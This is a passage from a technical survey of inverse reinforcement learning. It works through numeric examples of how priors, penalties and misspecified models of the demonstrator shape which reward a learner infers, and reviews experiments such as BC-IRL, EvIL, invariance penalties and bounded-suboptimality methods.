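Confusing the choice of a policy with the choice of a reward can make the entropy bonus seem more powerful than it is. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) write in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* that a maximum-entropy objective effectively deals with the problem that many rewards fit. Audiffren, Valko and colleagues (2026) describe its effect more exactly in *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they explain that many policies match an expert's feature expectations and maximising entropy singles out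 one of them. Several rewards can still produce that policy.

### Dividing the credit between two features

Every such penalty is equivalent to a prior, a probability distribution over rewards that the learner holds before seeing any data, with $P(w)\propto e^{-\lambda\Omega(w)}$. Bayes' rule then compares two candidates $w$ and $w'$ after the learner has seen data $D$:

$$\frac{P(w\mid D)}{P(w'\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid w)}{P(D\mid w')}\times\frac{P(w)}{P(w')}.$$

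If both rewards fit equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, however many recordings there are. The relative probability of the two rewards then stays at its prior value, so a penalty that favours one of them reflects an assumption rather than evidence from the recordings.

The example of the driver who always chose between a paved, lit road and a dark dirt road illustrates the assumptions behind different penalties. The recordings fix the sum of the weights for paving and lighting at 1. Suppose the penalty is too weak to change this sum. The table gives the penalty for four pairs of weights that all fit the recordings.

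| Penalty | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (3, −2) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 13 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Sum of absolute values | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Any split without negative weights |
| Squared distance from (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | (1, 0) |

The squared penalty divides the credit equally. The absolute-value penalty is the same for every non-negative split, so the one an algorithm settles on depends on accidents such as where its search began. The last penalty encodes a prior belief that drivers care about paving, and the learned reward reflects that belief unchanged.

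Even with the first two penalties, the result depends on choices that have nothing to do with the driver. If the designer records the number of street lamps instead of whether the road is lit, and every lit road has ten lamps, lighting can explain the same behaviour with a tenth of the weight. The squared penalty then gives lighting 99% of the credit, and the absolute-value penalty gives it all.

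The squared penalty works well as a hedge. In the town where the driver must choose between a paved dark road and a lit dirt road, the weights (0.5, 0.5) give both roads the same value. A learner that then picks at random has an expected regret of 0.5 whether the driver cares only about paving or only about lighting, while a learner that puts all its weight on the wrong feature has a regret of 1. Hedging can also cause mistakes. Suppose the driver cares only about paving and must choose between a paved dark road with a toll worth 0.7 and a free, dark dirt road. The paved road is worth 0.3 more to the driver, but the learner values it at $0.5-0.7=-0.2$ and takes the dirt road. With the weights (1, 0), it would have taken the paved road.

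The absolute-value penalty helps most when few features matter and the demonstrations vary the features separately. It tends to set the weights of unneeded features to exactly zero, so coincidences in a small set of demonstrations affect the learned reward less. If the features always occur together, the penalty may just as easily remove the one that matters.

A prior that looks neutral can still be biased, as *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows for the most popular prior over rewards.

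### The widest margin

Ng and Russell knew that their feasible set included useless rewards such as the all-zero one, so they added a rule for choosing. Among the rewards that fit, it prefers the one that makes the expert's action beat the next-best action by as much as possible, added up over states. Korkmaz gives a version of the rule as a linear program. In the notation used earlier for rewards that depend on the state, it is

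$$\max_r\ \sum_s\ \min_{a\ne\pi(s)}\Big(\mathbb E\big[V^\pi(s')\mid s,\pi(s)\big]-\mathbb E\big[V^\pi(s')\mid s,a\big]\Big),$$

with a limit on the size of the rewards, because otherwise the learner could widen every margin just by multiplying the reward.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, compare this rule to maximising opportunity cost, the value an agent would have lost by doing something else. Using it amounts to assuming that the expert's choices were clearly better than the alternatives.

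In the three rooms, suppose M is worth 0, R is worth 1, and L can be worth from −10 to 1. The margins add up to $2.9-r_L$, which is 2 for the snack reward and 12.9 for the pit reward, so the rule selects the pit reward. If someone locks the door to R, the learner stays in M. This is right if L contains a pit, but gives up 8.1 in value if L contains a snack.

This apparent caution depends on the limits placed on the rewards. If all three rewards can vary between −1 and 1, (−1, −1, 1) has the widest margin, and it makes L and M equally bad. A learner in M with the door locked then has no reason to avoid L, even if L contains a pit.

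The margin rule should help when the expert's alternatives were much worse. It misleads when the expert chose between nearly equal options, such as food worth 1 and a snack worth 0.9, because it turns the second-best option into something to avoid. It also can't distinguish a reward from its shaped version, since both have the same margins. In the two-button game, with rewards between −1 and 1, the margin is widest when button $a$ and room X are each worth 1 and button $b$ and room Y are each worth −1. After the wires are swapped, each button leads to a total reward of 0, so the learner is indifferent between them.

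### Why flexible maximum-entropy rewards overfit

For a reward with parameters $\psi$, a common form of the maximum-entropy loss is

$$-\,\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\text{expert}}\big[R_\psi(\tau)\big]+\log Z(\psi),\qquad Z(\psi)=\sum_\tau e^{R_\psi(\tau)},$$

where $R_\psi(\tau)$ is the total reward along trajectory $\tau$ and the sum in $Z$ covers every possible trajectory. The loss falls when the reward for a demonstrated trajectory rises, and when the reward for any other trajectory falls. If the reward has only a few features, it can't rise in one place without rising wherever the same features occur. A neural network that takes raw positions as input has no such restriction. It can give high rewards near the demonstrated states and low ones everywhere else.

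An agent moves along a line with its goal at 0, and a demonstration shows it walking from 5 to 0. One possible reward is $-|x|$. Another is $5-x$ along the demonstrated stretch and 0 for every negative $x$. From a start at −5, the best policy under either reward is to walk to the goal. Under $-|x|$, each step towards the goal earns more than the last, but under the other reward the agent earns 0 until it arrives. A planner that knows the whole map can reach the goal with either reward, but an agent that learns by trial and error may never find it with the second.

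Szot, Zhang and colleagues (*BC-IRL*, 2023) found this pattern in a simulated task where a point moves across a plane to a goal at the centre. The four demonstrations started from the corners. AIRL and the other maximum-entropy methods learned an X-shaped reward, high along the four paths and uniformly low between them.

### Judging a reward by the policy it trains

BC-IRL replaces the maximum-entropy loss with one that measures how closely a policy trained on the learned reward imitates the expert. It repeats four steps.

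1. Run the current policy and score the states it visits with the current reward $R_\psi$.
2. Adjust the policy's parameters slightly to earn more of that reward, so that $\theta'=\theta+\alpha\,g(\theta,\psi)$, where $g$ is the estimated direction of improvement and $\alpha$ is the step size.
3. Measure the imitation loss, the average squared difference between the new policy's actions and the expert's in the demonstrated states.
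4. Work out how a change in $\psi$ would have changed this loss through step 2, and adjust $\psi$ to reduce it.

The inner loop (steps 1 and 2) trains the policy, and the outer loop (steps 3 and 4) trains the reward. Despite the name, behavioural cloning never updates the policy directly.

A simple example shows how the two loops connect. An agent moves a distance $\theta$ along a line and receives the reward $\psi x$ for ending at $x$. The expert moves −1. If the agent starts with $\theta=0$ and the step size is $\alpha=0.1$, the inner loop gives $\theta'=0.1\psi$, and the imitation loss is $(0.1\psi+1)^2$. At $\psi=0$ the slope of this loss is 0.2, so the outer loop makes $\psi$ negative, and moving left then earns more reward than moving right.

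This method also favours some feasible rewards over others, selecting those whose shaping helps a policy learn quickly. Because the policy explores during training, that shaping has to work in states away from the demonstrations. On the plane, BC-IRL learned a reward that rose towards the goal from every direction.

Szot and colleagues then trained new policies from starting points outside the demonstrated areas. After 5 million steps, the average squared distance from the goal was 0.04 with BC-IRL's reward, 0.53 with AIRL's and 0.36 with an exact maximum-entropy method. The last two averages are very uncertain, with standard errors larger than the averages. With 15 million steps, AIRL's policies came within 0.08, so its reward mostly had the right optimum but was hard to learn from.

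A larger test used a simulated robot arm with seven joints. The demonstrations covered 100 goals inside a 0.2-metre cube, and the test goals came from larger cubes. The table gives success rates.

| What the learner carried over | 0.4-metre cube | 0.55-metre cube |
|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL reward | 100% | 76% |
| AIRL reward | 94% | 34% |
| BC-IRL policy, no retraining | 70% | 48% |
| AIRL policy, no retraining | 57% | 38% |
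| Behavioural cloning | 56% | 35% |

In the largest cube, AIRL's reward was no better than copying the expert, while BC-IRL's reward more than doubled the success rate. However, this is a reaching task, where moving closer to the target is almost always better.

The advantage nearly disappeared when Szot and colleagues put an obstacle on the plane. From new starting points, the squared distance was 0.79 for BC-IRL and 0.83 for exact maximum entropy. Even from the original starting points, a new policy trained on BC-IRL's reward ended 0.62 from the goal, while the policy trained alongside the reward reached 0.08. BC-IRL starts each round with the previous round's policy, so its reward may suit a policy that is already good. McKinney and colleagues suspected the same cause in their experiments on preferences. A simple hand-written reward for getting closer to the goal also beat BC-IRL's in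 the obstacle task.

### Rewards that new policies can learn from

Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *EvIL*, studied the same problem in harder simulations of walking and hopping robots. They didn't compare their method with BC-IRL, so we can't tell from BC-IRL's results on simpler tasks how it would have done on these.

They started from GAIL, which trains a classifier against a policy much as AIRL does. Older methods solved the whole planning problem each time they changed the reward, so any reward they returned had already trained a policy from scratch. GAIL and AIRL save computation by improving the policy only a little between changes, so they can return a reward that has never trained a policy from scratch. With 100 expert trajectories, the standard method's final reward trained poor policies even in the environment it came from. The four-legged ant ended with a negative return,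 and the other robots stopped improving well below the expert's level.

Sapora and colleagues made several changes, most of which widen the range of behaviour the reward has to score. The classifier trains on trajectories from all earlier policies instead of just the latest. The reward is the average of five classifiers, each trained against a different policy. They occasionally reset a policy to random behaviour, so the classifier keeps training on examples of clumsy movement. They also used a gradient penalty, which discourages the classifier's output from changing too sharply. New policies trained on the resulting reward did much better, though they sometimes learned slowly.

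To speed them up, the researchers added potential shaping afterwards. They searched for a potential by evolution, testing 64 random variations in each of 300 generations and moving towards those under which a policy learned fastest. That takes 19,200 partial training runs, which would be practical only in a simulator that needs little compute. Using the expert's own value estimates as the potential avoids this search. It helped the ant but slowed training for the other three robots, perhaps because those estimates are accurate only in states that a good policy visits.

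The shaped reward also transferred better than behavioural cloning when 5% of the robots' actions became random and when the lengths of their limbs changed. By the shaping theorem, the potential can't have changed which policy was optimal, so it helped only by making that policy easier to find. The same potential could slow learning in a very different environment, such as one where the gait that was fastest in the simulator makes the robot fall.

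### Few switches and few features

Some priors describe the structure of the reward instead of its size. Shehab and colleagues study rewards that change over time, such as those of an animal that explores until it gets thirsty, looks for water and then goes home. These rewards are much more ambiguous than fixed ones, because a soft-optimal agent's behaviour leaves one number undetermined for every state at every time step.

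The sparsity prior picks the feasible reward that changes least often. The algorithm starts at the last time step and works backwards, extending each period of constant reward until no single reward can explain the behaviour, then starting a new one. This greedy procedure provably finds the smallest possible number of changes.

Unlike a squared penalty, this prior can be inconsistent with the data. For example, in a grid with 25 cells and 5 actions, assuming that the reward stays constant for two steps gives 250 equations in 175 unknowns. If these equations have no solution, the reward must have changed.

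With finite data, though, the prior makes the algorithm miss real changes in the reward. Shehab and colleagues simulated rewards that switched five times in 50 steps. The algorithm found all five switches with 8 million trajectories, but an average of only 3.5 with 1 million and 1.1 with 200,000. It allows for error in the estimated policy, and with little data the margin is wide enough for one reward to fit several periods. The prior suits an agent whose goals rarely change and whose behaviour has been recorded for a very long time. With only a few hundred trials of an animal's behaviour, the algorithm would probably merge thirst and hunger into one goal.

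The rank prior assumes instead that a few features explain the reward at all times, with weights that may change at every step. These features don't have to be specified in advance. If the rewards for each time step form a column of a matrix, the rank of the matrix is the number of features needed to build all the columns, so the learner looks for the feasible reward with the lowest rank. Since minimising rank is hard, Shehab and colleagues minimise the *nuclear norm*, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is the closest convex approximation.

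To test transfer, they learned a reward in an open grid with two features, being at home and being at the water. They then computed the optimal policy for that reward in two new grids, one with added walls and one with "sticky" cells that held the agent in place 80% of the time. The table shows the log-likelihood of the true agent's behaviour in each new grid under each policy, so higher values are better.

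| Source of the policy | Walls | Sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.2495 | −1.2223 |
| Reward with the rank prior | −1.2516 | −1.2438 |
| Old policy, unchanged | −1.2851 | −1.3021 |
| Reward from dynamic IRL | −1.3546 | −1.2778 |
| Constant reward from maximum entropy | −1.3236 | −1.3279 |

In the grid with walls, the rank prior closed 94% of the gap between keeping the old policy and using the true reward, while both rival methods did worse than the old policy. In the sticky grid, the rank prior closed 73% of the gap. But the true reward had exactly the structure that the rank prior assumes, and the learner knew the expert's policy perfectly. The constant reward could not match the true one, which changed over time. The rank prior would be a bad match for an agent with many separate concerns that each matter only briefly, because it would tend to blend them into a few. Shehab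 and colleagues didn't test how well the sparsity prior transfers.

### Terms that explain every demonstrator

Several demonstrators can provide information that one cannot, but combining their recordings loses some of it. Suppose two drivers both value paving at 1. Anna also values lighting at 1, while Ben finds it dazzling and values it at −1. Choosing between a lit and a dark road, both paved, Anna takes the lit one 73% of the time and Ben 27%. A learner that treats 40 recordings from Anna and 10 from Ben as one driver's finds that the lit road was chosen 64% of the time and infers that lighting is worth 0.57, a value that depends on how many recordings each driver made.

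An invariance penalty keeps the recordings separate and looks for a reward that explains each driver equally well. Ovinnikov and colleagues take the loss $L_e$ for each demonstrator $e$ and ask whether multiplying the whole reward by a constant $c$ would improve the fit:

$$\Omega(R)=\sum_e\Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial c}L_e(c\,R)\Big|_{c=1}\Big)^2.$$

The penalty is zero only if $c=1$ already fits every driver's recordings best. If lighting has a positive weight, Ben's recordings would fit better with a smaller or reversed reward, and the same is true of Anna's if the weight is negative. A lighting weight of zero satisfies both drivers, and a paving weight of 1 fits both drivers' choices between paved and dirt roads. A strong penalty therefore keeps the weight on paving and removes the weight on lighting.

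This assumes that the demonstrators share one underlying goal and differ only in ways that don't matter for the task. If lighting prevents accidents and Ben is reckless, the penalty removes something the car needs. Ovinnikov and colleagues acknowledge that features chosen this way tend to be too conservative.

The penalty also can't detect a mistake that is consistent with every demonstrator's behaviour. If every road Anna and Ben drove on was either both paved and lit or neither, and Anna took the paved, lit road as often as Ben did, their choices would give no reason to favour paving over lighting as the explanation. Similarly, the false reward of −1 for pressing $a$ perfectly explained the behaviour of two button players with different preferences, so its invariance penalty is zero.

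Ovinnikov and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots. They learned rewards from ten demonstrations per robot, randomly changed the robots' body masses, and trained new policies. The table shows these policies' average returns under the true reward when AIRL learned the reward with no added penalty, a smoothness penalty or an invariance penalty.

| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness | Invariance |
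|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

Either penalty made a large difference for the hopper and the half-cheetah, and it hardly mattered which. The difference doesn't seem to come from removing individual preferences, because the demonstrators had none. The researchers varied the demonstrations by adding random noise to the actions of an already trained policy. Sapora and colleagues' results suggest that AIRL's unpenalised reward may have failed for the walker and hopper because new policies couldn't learn from it at all, whatever the robots' masses. Consistent with this, Ovinnikov and colleagues found that the penalty had no significant effect on the policies that trained alongside the reward.

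The strength of the penalty also mattered, and the best value differed from robot to robot. The researchers tried several strengths, with more settings for invariance than for smoothness, and reported the best for each robot. Someone without the true reward would have to choose the strength another way.

### Smooth rewards

The smoothness penalty in that table is a *Lipschitz* penalty, which discourages the classifier's output from changing quickly between similar inputs. It builds in the assumption that similar situations deserve similar rewards. That assumption makes sense when the reward depends on the distance to a goal, and the penalty can spread guidance from the demonstrated states to their neighbours. But for the humanoid, it cut the average return by 60%, although the runs varied widely. The experiment doesn't show why. One possibility is that a humanoid about to fall is in nearly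 the same position as one that can still recover, so a smooth reward can't distinguish them well enough.

Audiffren and colleagues apply the same assumption to whole trajectories. They add recordings of unknown quality, such as ordinary drivers alongside an expert, and penalise a reward for giving different totals to similar trajectories:

$$\Omega(w)\propto\sum_{\tau,\tau'}k(\tau,\tau')\,\big(w\cdot(\phi_\tau-\phi_{\tau'})\big)^2.$$

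Here $\phi_\tau$ is the sum of the features along trajectory $\tau$, and $k$ measures how similar two trajectories are. Audiffren and colleagues expect the extra recordings to help if they include behaviour like the expert's. They warn that results can be worse than with no penalty if the recordings come from very different behaviour, or if $k$ is high for trajectories with dissimilar features.

A car that passes 10 centimetres from a pedestrian and one that hits the pedestrian may have almost the same path and speed. If the reward could change by at most 10 per metre, the rewards for the two positions could differ by at most 1, whereas the true difference in the earlier example was 1,000.

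## Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator

Every method so far relies on a behaviour model to connect what a demonstrator does with what they want. If that model is wrong, the feasible set may exclude the true reward, in which case no penalty or prior can select it.

Suppose a café is three steps from someone's door and a restaurant is five steps away. They value a visit to the café at 1 and a visit to the restaurant at 5, and each step on the way multiplies the value by 0.9. But they only plan four steps ahead, so they never consider the restaurant and always go to the café. A learner that assumes the person is exactly optimal infers that the restaurant's worth $r$ satisfies $0.9^5r\le0.9^3$, so $r$ is at most 1.23. More recordings of the same walk would only make the learner more confident in this wrong estimate.

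### A reward and a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner could infer if it assumed nothing about how people plan. They modelled behaviour as having two hidden causes, a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$. The planner turns any reward into a policy and contains all of the person's foresight, habits and biases. The learner observes only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$.

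The second premise makes the learner's task easier by assuming that it knows the person's policy perfectly, including what they would do in states they have never visited. The learner could therefore learn nothing more from watching them.

Even so, the learner can't rule out any reward, because for every reward there is some planner that turns it into the observed policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs $\pi$. In the three rooms, where the expert walks from M to R and stays there, all of these pairs explain the walk:

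| Planner | Reward for (L, M, R) | Best action in M under this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | (−10, 0, 1) | Go to R |
| Anti-rational, always choosing the worst policy | (10, 0, −1) | Go to L |
| Indifferent, walking to R whatever the reward | (0, 0, 0) | Anything |

If the first pair is correct and the learner picks the second, it walks into the pit even though the door to R is open, and its regret is 99. Locking doors or rewiring buttons would not help tell the pairs apart, because the anti-rational planner with the negated reward behaves the same as the rational expert in every environment. This ambiguity is therefore worse than the experimental kind that Amin and Singh described.

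### Why simplicity does not help

The usual response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity $K$ of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that produces both. Write $p_\pi$ for the indifferent planner. Then, for every pair $(p,R)$ that explains the behaviour,

$$K(\pi)\le K(p,R)+c_1,\qquad K(p_\pi,0)\le K(\pi)+c_2.$$

The first inequality holds because a program that contains $p$ and $R$ needs only one more instruction to compute $\pi$. The second holds because a program that contains $\pi$ needs only a few more lines to define a planner that always outputs it. Together they imply the indifferent pair is at most $c_1+c_2$ longer than the shortest explanation. Both constants are small in any reasonable programming language.

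The same argument works for a planner that considers only the immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. Like the cloning reward in the section on shaping, this reward describes the behaviour without explaining it. Favouring simplicity doesn't distinguish a reward from its opposite either, because negating both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program's length.

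Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the right pair is considerably more complex than these. A realistic planner would have to include, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems weaker for wine. It would also have to specify which choices are mistakes, and people disagree about that. The problem of the opposite reward doesn't depend on this conjecture.

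Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. The indifferent pair is still among the simplest when the measure counts the program's running time. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help, since these pairs have nearly all their complexity in one of the two.

### Assumptions and evidence from outside the behaviour

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share *normative assumptions* that they can't have learned from observation alone. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

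Fairly weak assumptions can rule out the absurd explanations in the three rooms. If the learner assumes that the expert does better than someone moving at random, it can rule out the anti-rational and indifferent planners. If it also assumes that the reward depends only on the room, it can rule out the reward for "whatever the person does". These assumptions don't help much with the person who goes to the café, because poor foresight and a preference for the café are both reasonable explanations, and under either one the person does better than random.

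Psychology can help avoid wrong assumptions about the demonstrator. Armstrong and Mindermann describe how Evans and colleagues infer a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead. However, calling something a bias involves a judgement about what the person wanted. In an experiment by Slovic and Tversky, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

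The learner could also look at how the demonstrator makes decisions. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her hand, but Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice stays in. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the winning pair. Her rewards in these two cases are exactly opposite.

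If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to tell which version she was. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and stay in if it was above half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and stay in if it was below half. But we could only tell them apart this way if we knew that a variable called "chance of winning" really represented that, and a human brain has no labelled variables.

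### Good predictions from a wrong model

A model of the demonstrator can fit the demonstrations perfectly and still be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is exactly Boltzmann-rational for some reward, so a good fit is no evidence that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational.

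Suppose a robot fetches lunch for the person who plans four steps ahead, starting one step from the café and five from the restaurant. Even if the learner gives the restaurant the highest value it considers possible, 1.23, the restaurant scores 0.73 and the café 0.9, so the robot goes to the café. The restaurant would have been worth 2.95 to the person, so the regret is 2.05. The person would also have gone to the café from there, as the learner correctly predicts, because the restaurant is again too far away for them to consider. Recordings that start one step from the café and four from the restaurant would expose the mistake, because the person would then choose the restaurant.

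*Human irrationality* (2021) gives a similar example of a short-sighted walker and measures how much such mistakes matter in random environments and a driving task. When the learner knew which kind of irrationality the simulated person had, some kinds made the reward harder to infer and others made it easier. Treating everyone as Boltzmann-rational harmed inference much more than the differences between these kinds did.

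Steinhardt and Evans discussed three sources of such errors in a 2017 essay: biases, missing information and long-term plans. The short-sighted walker has a bias. Information is missing when the learner has no record of something the demonstrator knew. Suppose a driver hears on the radio every morning that a bridge is closed and takes a detour that adds ten minutes. If the recordings leave out the radio, the learner infers that the driver dislikes the bridge enough to spend ten minutes avoiding it. Its predictions are correct until the bridge reopens, after which the learner wastes ten minutes on every trip by still taking the detour.

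A learner can infer the wrong reward when the demonstrator is following a long-term plan whose reward comes after the recordings end. Someone saving for a house may put money into an account every month for ten years. A learner that sees only a few months at a time could infer that the deposits themselves are rewarding, and it would keep saving after the person had bought the house. Longer recordings would help, as would asking what the money was for.

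### Which mistakes the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate determined exactly how far a demonstrator can depart from each standard behaviour model before the learned reward becomes unreliable. Let $f$ be the model the learner assumes and $g$ the rule the demonstrator follows. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward $\hat R$ that satisfies $f(\hat R)=g(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward. The model is robust to this error if every such $\hat R$ has the same optimal policies as $R^*$ or, by a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order.

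| Assumed model | Mistakes that preserve the optimal policies | Mistakes that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal | None | None |
| Soft-optimal | Some, with no simple description | A wrong temperature |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the demonstrator sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong temperature |

Boltzmann-rationality is the most robust of the three assumptions, because it only requires the demonstrator to take the best action most often. The short-sighted walker breaks this condition, and so can a soft-optimal driver. Suppose the left branch of a fork leads to one road worth 1, and the right branch leads to two roads worth 0.5 each. A soft-optimal driver with temperature 1 also values having a choice of roads, so it values the right branch at $0.5+\log2\approx1.19$ and takes it 55% of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rationality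 wrongly concludes that the best road is on the right, and its regret is 0.5.

A wrong temperature only rescales the learned reward, which is harmless until someone combines that reward with a known cost. For example, if a driver acts with a temperature of 2 but the learner assumes 1, it will infer half the value the driver places on paving and may refuse a toll that the driver would pay.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. Skalse and Abate found that even a small error in either can produce a dissimilar reward, contrary to what they had expected in 2022.

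### Small errors in the discount factor and dynamics

Suppose the expert in the three rooms has a discount factor of 0.9 and the pit is real, but the learner assumes 0.91. The learner can then use potential shaping to add 910 to the reward for every step that ends in L and subtract 1,000 for every step that begins there. With a discount factor of 0.91, this doesn't change any decision, so the shaped reward explains the expert's walk as well as the true reward does.

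Now someone corrects the discount factor to 0.9 and computes a new policy. Going to L brings 910 immediately and a net loss of 90 on every later step, which adds up to

$$910-\frac{0.9\times90}{1-0.9}=100.$$

The pit contributes −90, so the total for entering L and staying is 10, compared with 9 for going to R. The agent therefore enters the pit, which gives a regret of 99. It would have gone to R if nobody had corrected the discount factor.

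With a larger potential, a smaller error in the discount factor is enough to have the same effect. If the potential in L were a million, an error of 0.00001 would be enough. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They use a distance between rewards that is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in the opposite order, and close to 0.5 for most pairs of rewards. However small the error in the discount factor, it is impossible to guarantee that the distance between the learned reward and the true reward is below 0.5, as long as actions have some effect on the environment.

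The same is true of the dynamics. Suppose the learner thinks an action leads to each of two rooms half the time, and it assigns a reward of 1,000 to entering the first room and −1,000 to entering the second. It expects an average reward of 0. If the action actually leads to the first room 51% of the time, the average is 20.

These are worst-case results, so one bad pair of rewards breaks the guarantee. A learner that limited its rewards to between −10 and 10 could not have added the 910 in the three rooms. Skalse and Abate agree that such restrictions may help, provided that the true reward satisfies them too. Their theorems imply that a designer who wants a guarantee has to assume something about the reward, but not that a slightly wrong discount factor usually causes a disaster.

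Skalse and Abate also show that a tiny change in the observed policy can reverse the learned ranking, as in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's example of a learner that inferred the negated reward.

### A more hopeful result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that when actions are continuous, a demonstrator can be almost identical to the assumed model and still lead the learner to a very wrong reward. But their construction changes the demonstrator's probabilities at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

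They then prove that under stronger assumptions the error stays under control. If $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the true and learned reward parameters, then

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\,D,$$

where $D$ is the average divergence between the demonstrator's action probabilities and the model's, and $c$ measures how sharply the behaviour singles out one set of parameters. With $D=0.01$ and $c=0.1$, the distance between the two sets of parameters is at most about 0.45. Improving the behaviour model reduces this limit. Tests in small grids and a lunar-landing game, with simulated biases and with one taken from human players, supported the optimistic result.

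The positive $c$ comes from the assumption of strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a weight makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues found simple navigation problems that break this rule. They also assume that only one reward fits the data best, which sets aside the ambiguity that most of the other methods try to address.

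Skalse and Abate object that the distance between reward parameters is a poor predictor of how a reward will behave, since two rewards can have similar parameters and still rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues accept that some environments greatly amplify small errors and that they can't bound regret without knowing where the reward will be used. Their result is a good reason to improve behaviour models when the reward has a few well-understood features and those features vary separately in the recordings, but it doesn't guarantee that the learned reward will transfer.

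### Limiting the mistakes instead of modelling them

A learner can also assume only how far people's choices may fall short of the best one, without assuming how they make mistakes. If it knows that the choice of the café may be up to 2.3 worse than the best choice, it can infer only that the restaurant is worth at most 5.13. The feasible set now includes the true value of 5, so the learner's conclusion is less specific than before but correct.

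*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* applies this idea to several imperfect demonstrators, none of whom needs to be optimal. Let $d_k$ record the share of time demonstrator $k$ spends on each action in each state, with later time discounted, and let $\varepsilon_k$ be the stated limit on their shortfall. The method keeps every reward $r$ for which

$$\max_d\ r\cdot d-r\cdot d_k\ \le\ \varepsilon_k\qquad\text{for every }k,$$

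where $d$ ranges over everything a policy could do. The rewards are non-negative and sum to 1, which fixes their scale.

Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set. The set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator's limit is smaller than the share of time they spend on new state-action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already covered. For example, if earlier demonstrators covered 50 pairs and the new one spends 20% of their time on new pairs, a limit below 0.004 guarantees that the set shrinks.

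The paper gives two conditions under which behaviour that is optimal for the true reward is also close to optimal for *every* reward not ruled out. One is that some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour. The other allows every demonstrator to be poor, as long as every seriously wrong reward conflicts with at least one demonstrator's record. This second condition requires tight limits on how far each demonstrator is assumed to fall short of optimal. If a demonstrator's true shortfall is 0.09 and the stated limit is 0.1, a wrong reward that raises the shortfall to 0.11 is ruled out, but a limit of 0.5 would not exclude it.

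The main test used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, some of which offered shortcuts. In one version, each demonstrator knew about one portal. In the other, the first knew about one, the second about two, and so on up to the twentieth, which was optimal. The table shows how far optimal behaviour fell short of the best possible score under the learned reward, so lower values are better.

| Demonstrators | Feasible set, 1 | Feasible set, 20 | Maximum entropy, 1 | Maximum entropy, 20 |
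|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one portal | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Each knows one more than the last | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |

The maximum-entropy method treats frequent behaviour as good behaviour. When only one demonstrator in twenty knows each portal, the detours that the other nineteen take outweigh the shortcut. A smaller test with a language model gave a similar result. Each of five demonstrators could use only one of five arithmetic tools. The learned model preferred a perfect answer to a nearly perfect one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

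The guarantee is limited because the set always includes a reward that is the same everywhere, which makes all behaviour optimal. To avoid choosing it, the method picks the reward under which the demonstrators beat a deliberately poor policy by the most. If a stated limit is too small, the set excludes the true reward, as it did with the café. When nobody knows the limits, the paper suggests starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. Neither test applied the learned reward under new dynamics.

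### When the demonstrator knows about the learner

All these models assume that people act as if nobody were learning from them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) drops this assumption and treats learning as a game between a person and a robot. Both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The person may therefore benefit from giving up some reward during the demonstration to make their preferences clearer.

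Suppose a driver who values paving at 1 exaggerates to teach a learner, taking the paved road 95% of the time instead of 73%. A learner that assumes the driver is behaving normally infers that paving is worth 2.9. It would then pay a toll of 2 to use a paved road, with a regret of 1. A learner that models the exaggeration can correct for it, but if it makes the same correction for someone driving normally, it infers that paving is worth only 0.34. The right inference depends on whether the person is teaching, and asking them may be the easiest way to find out.

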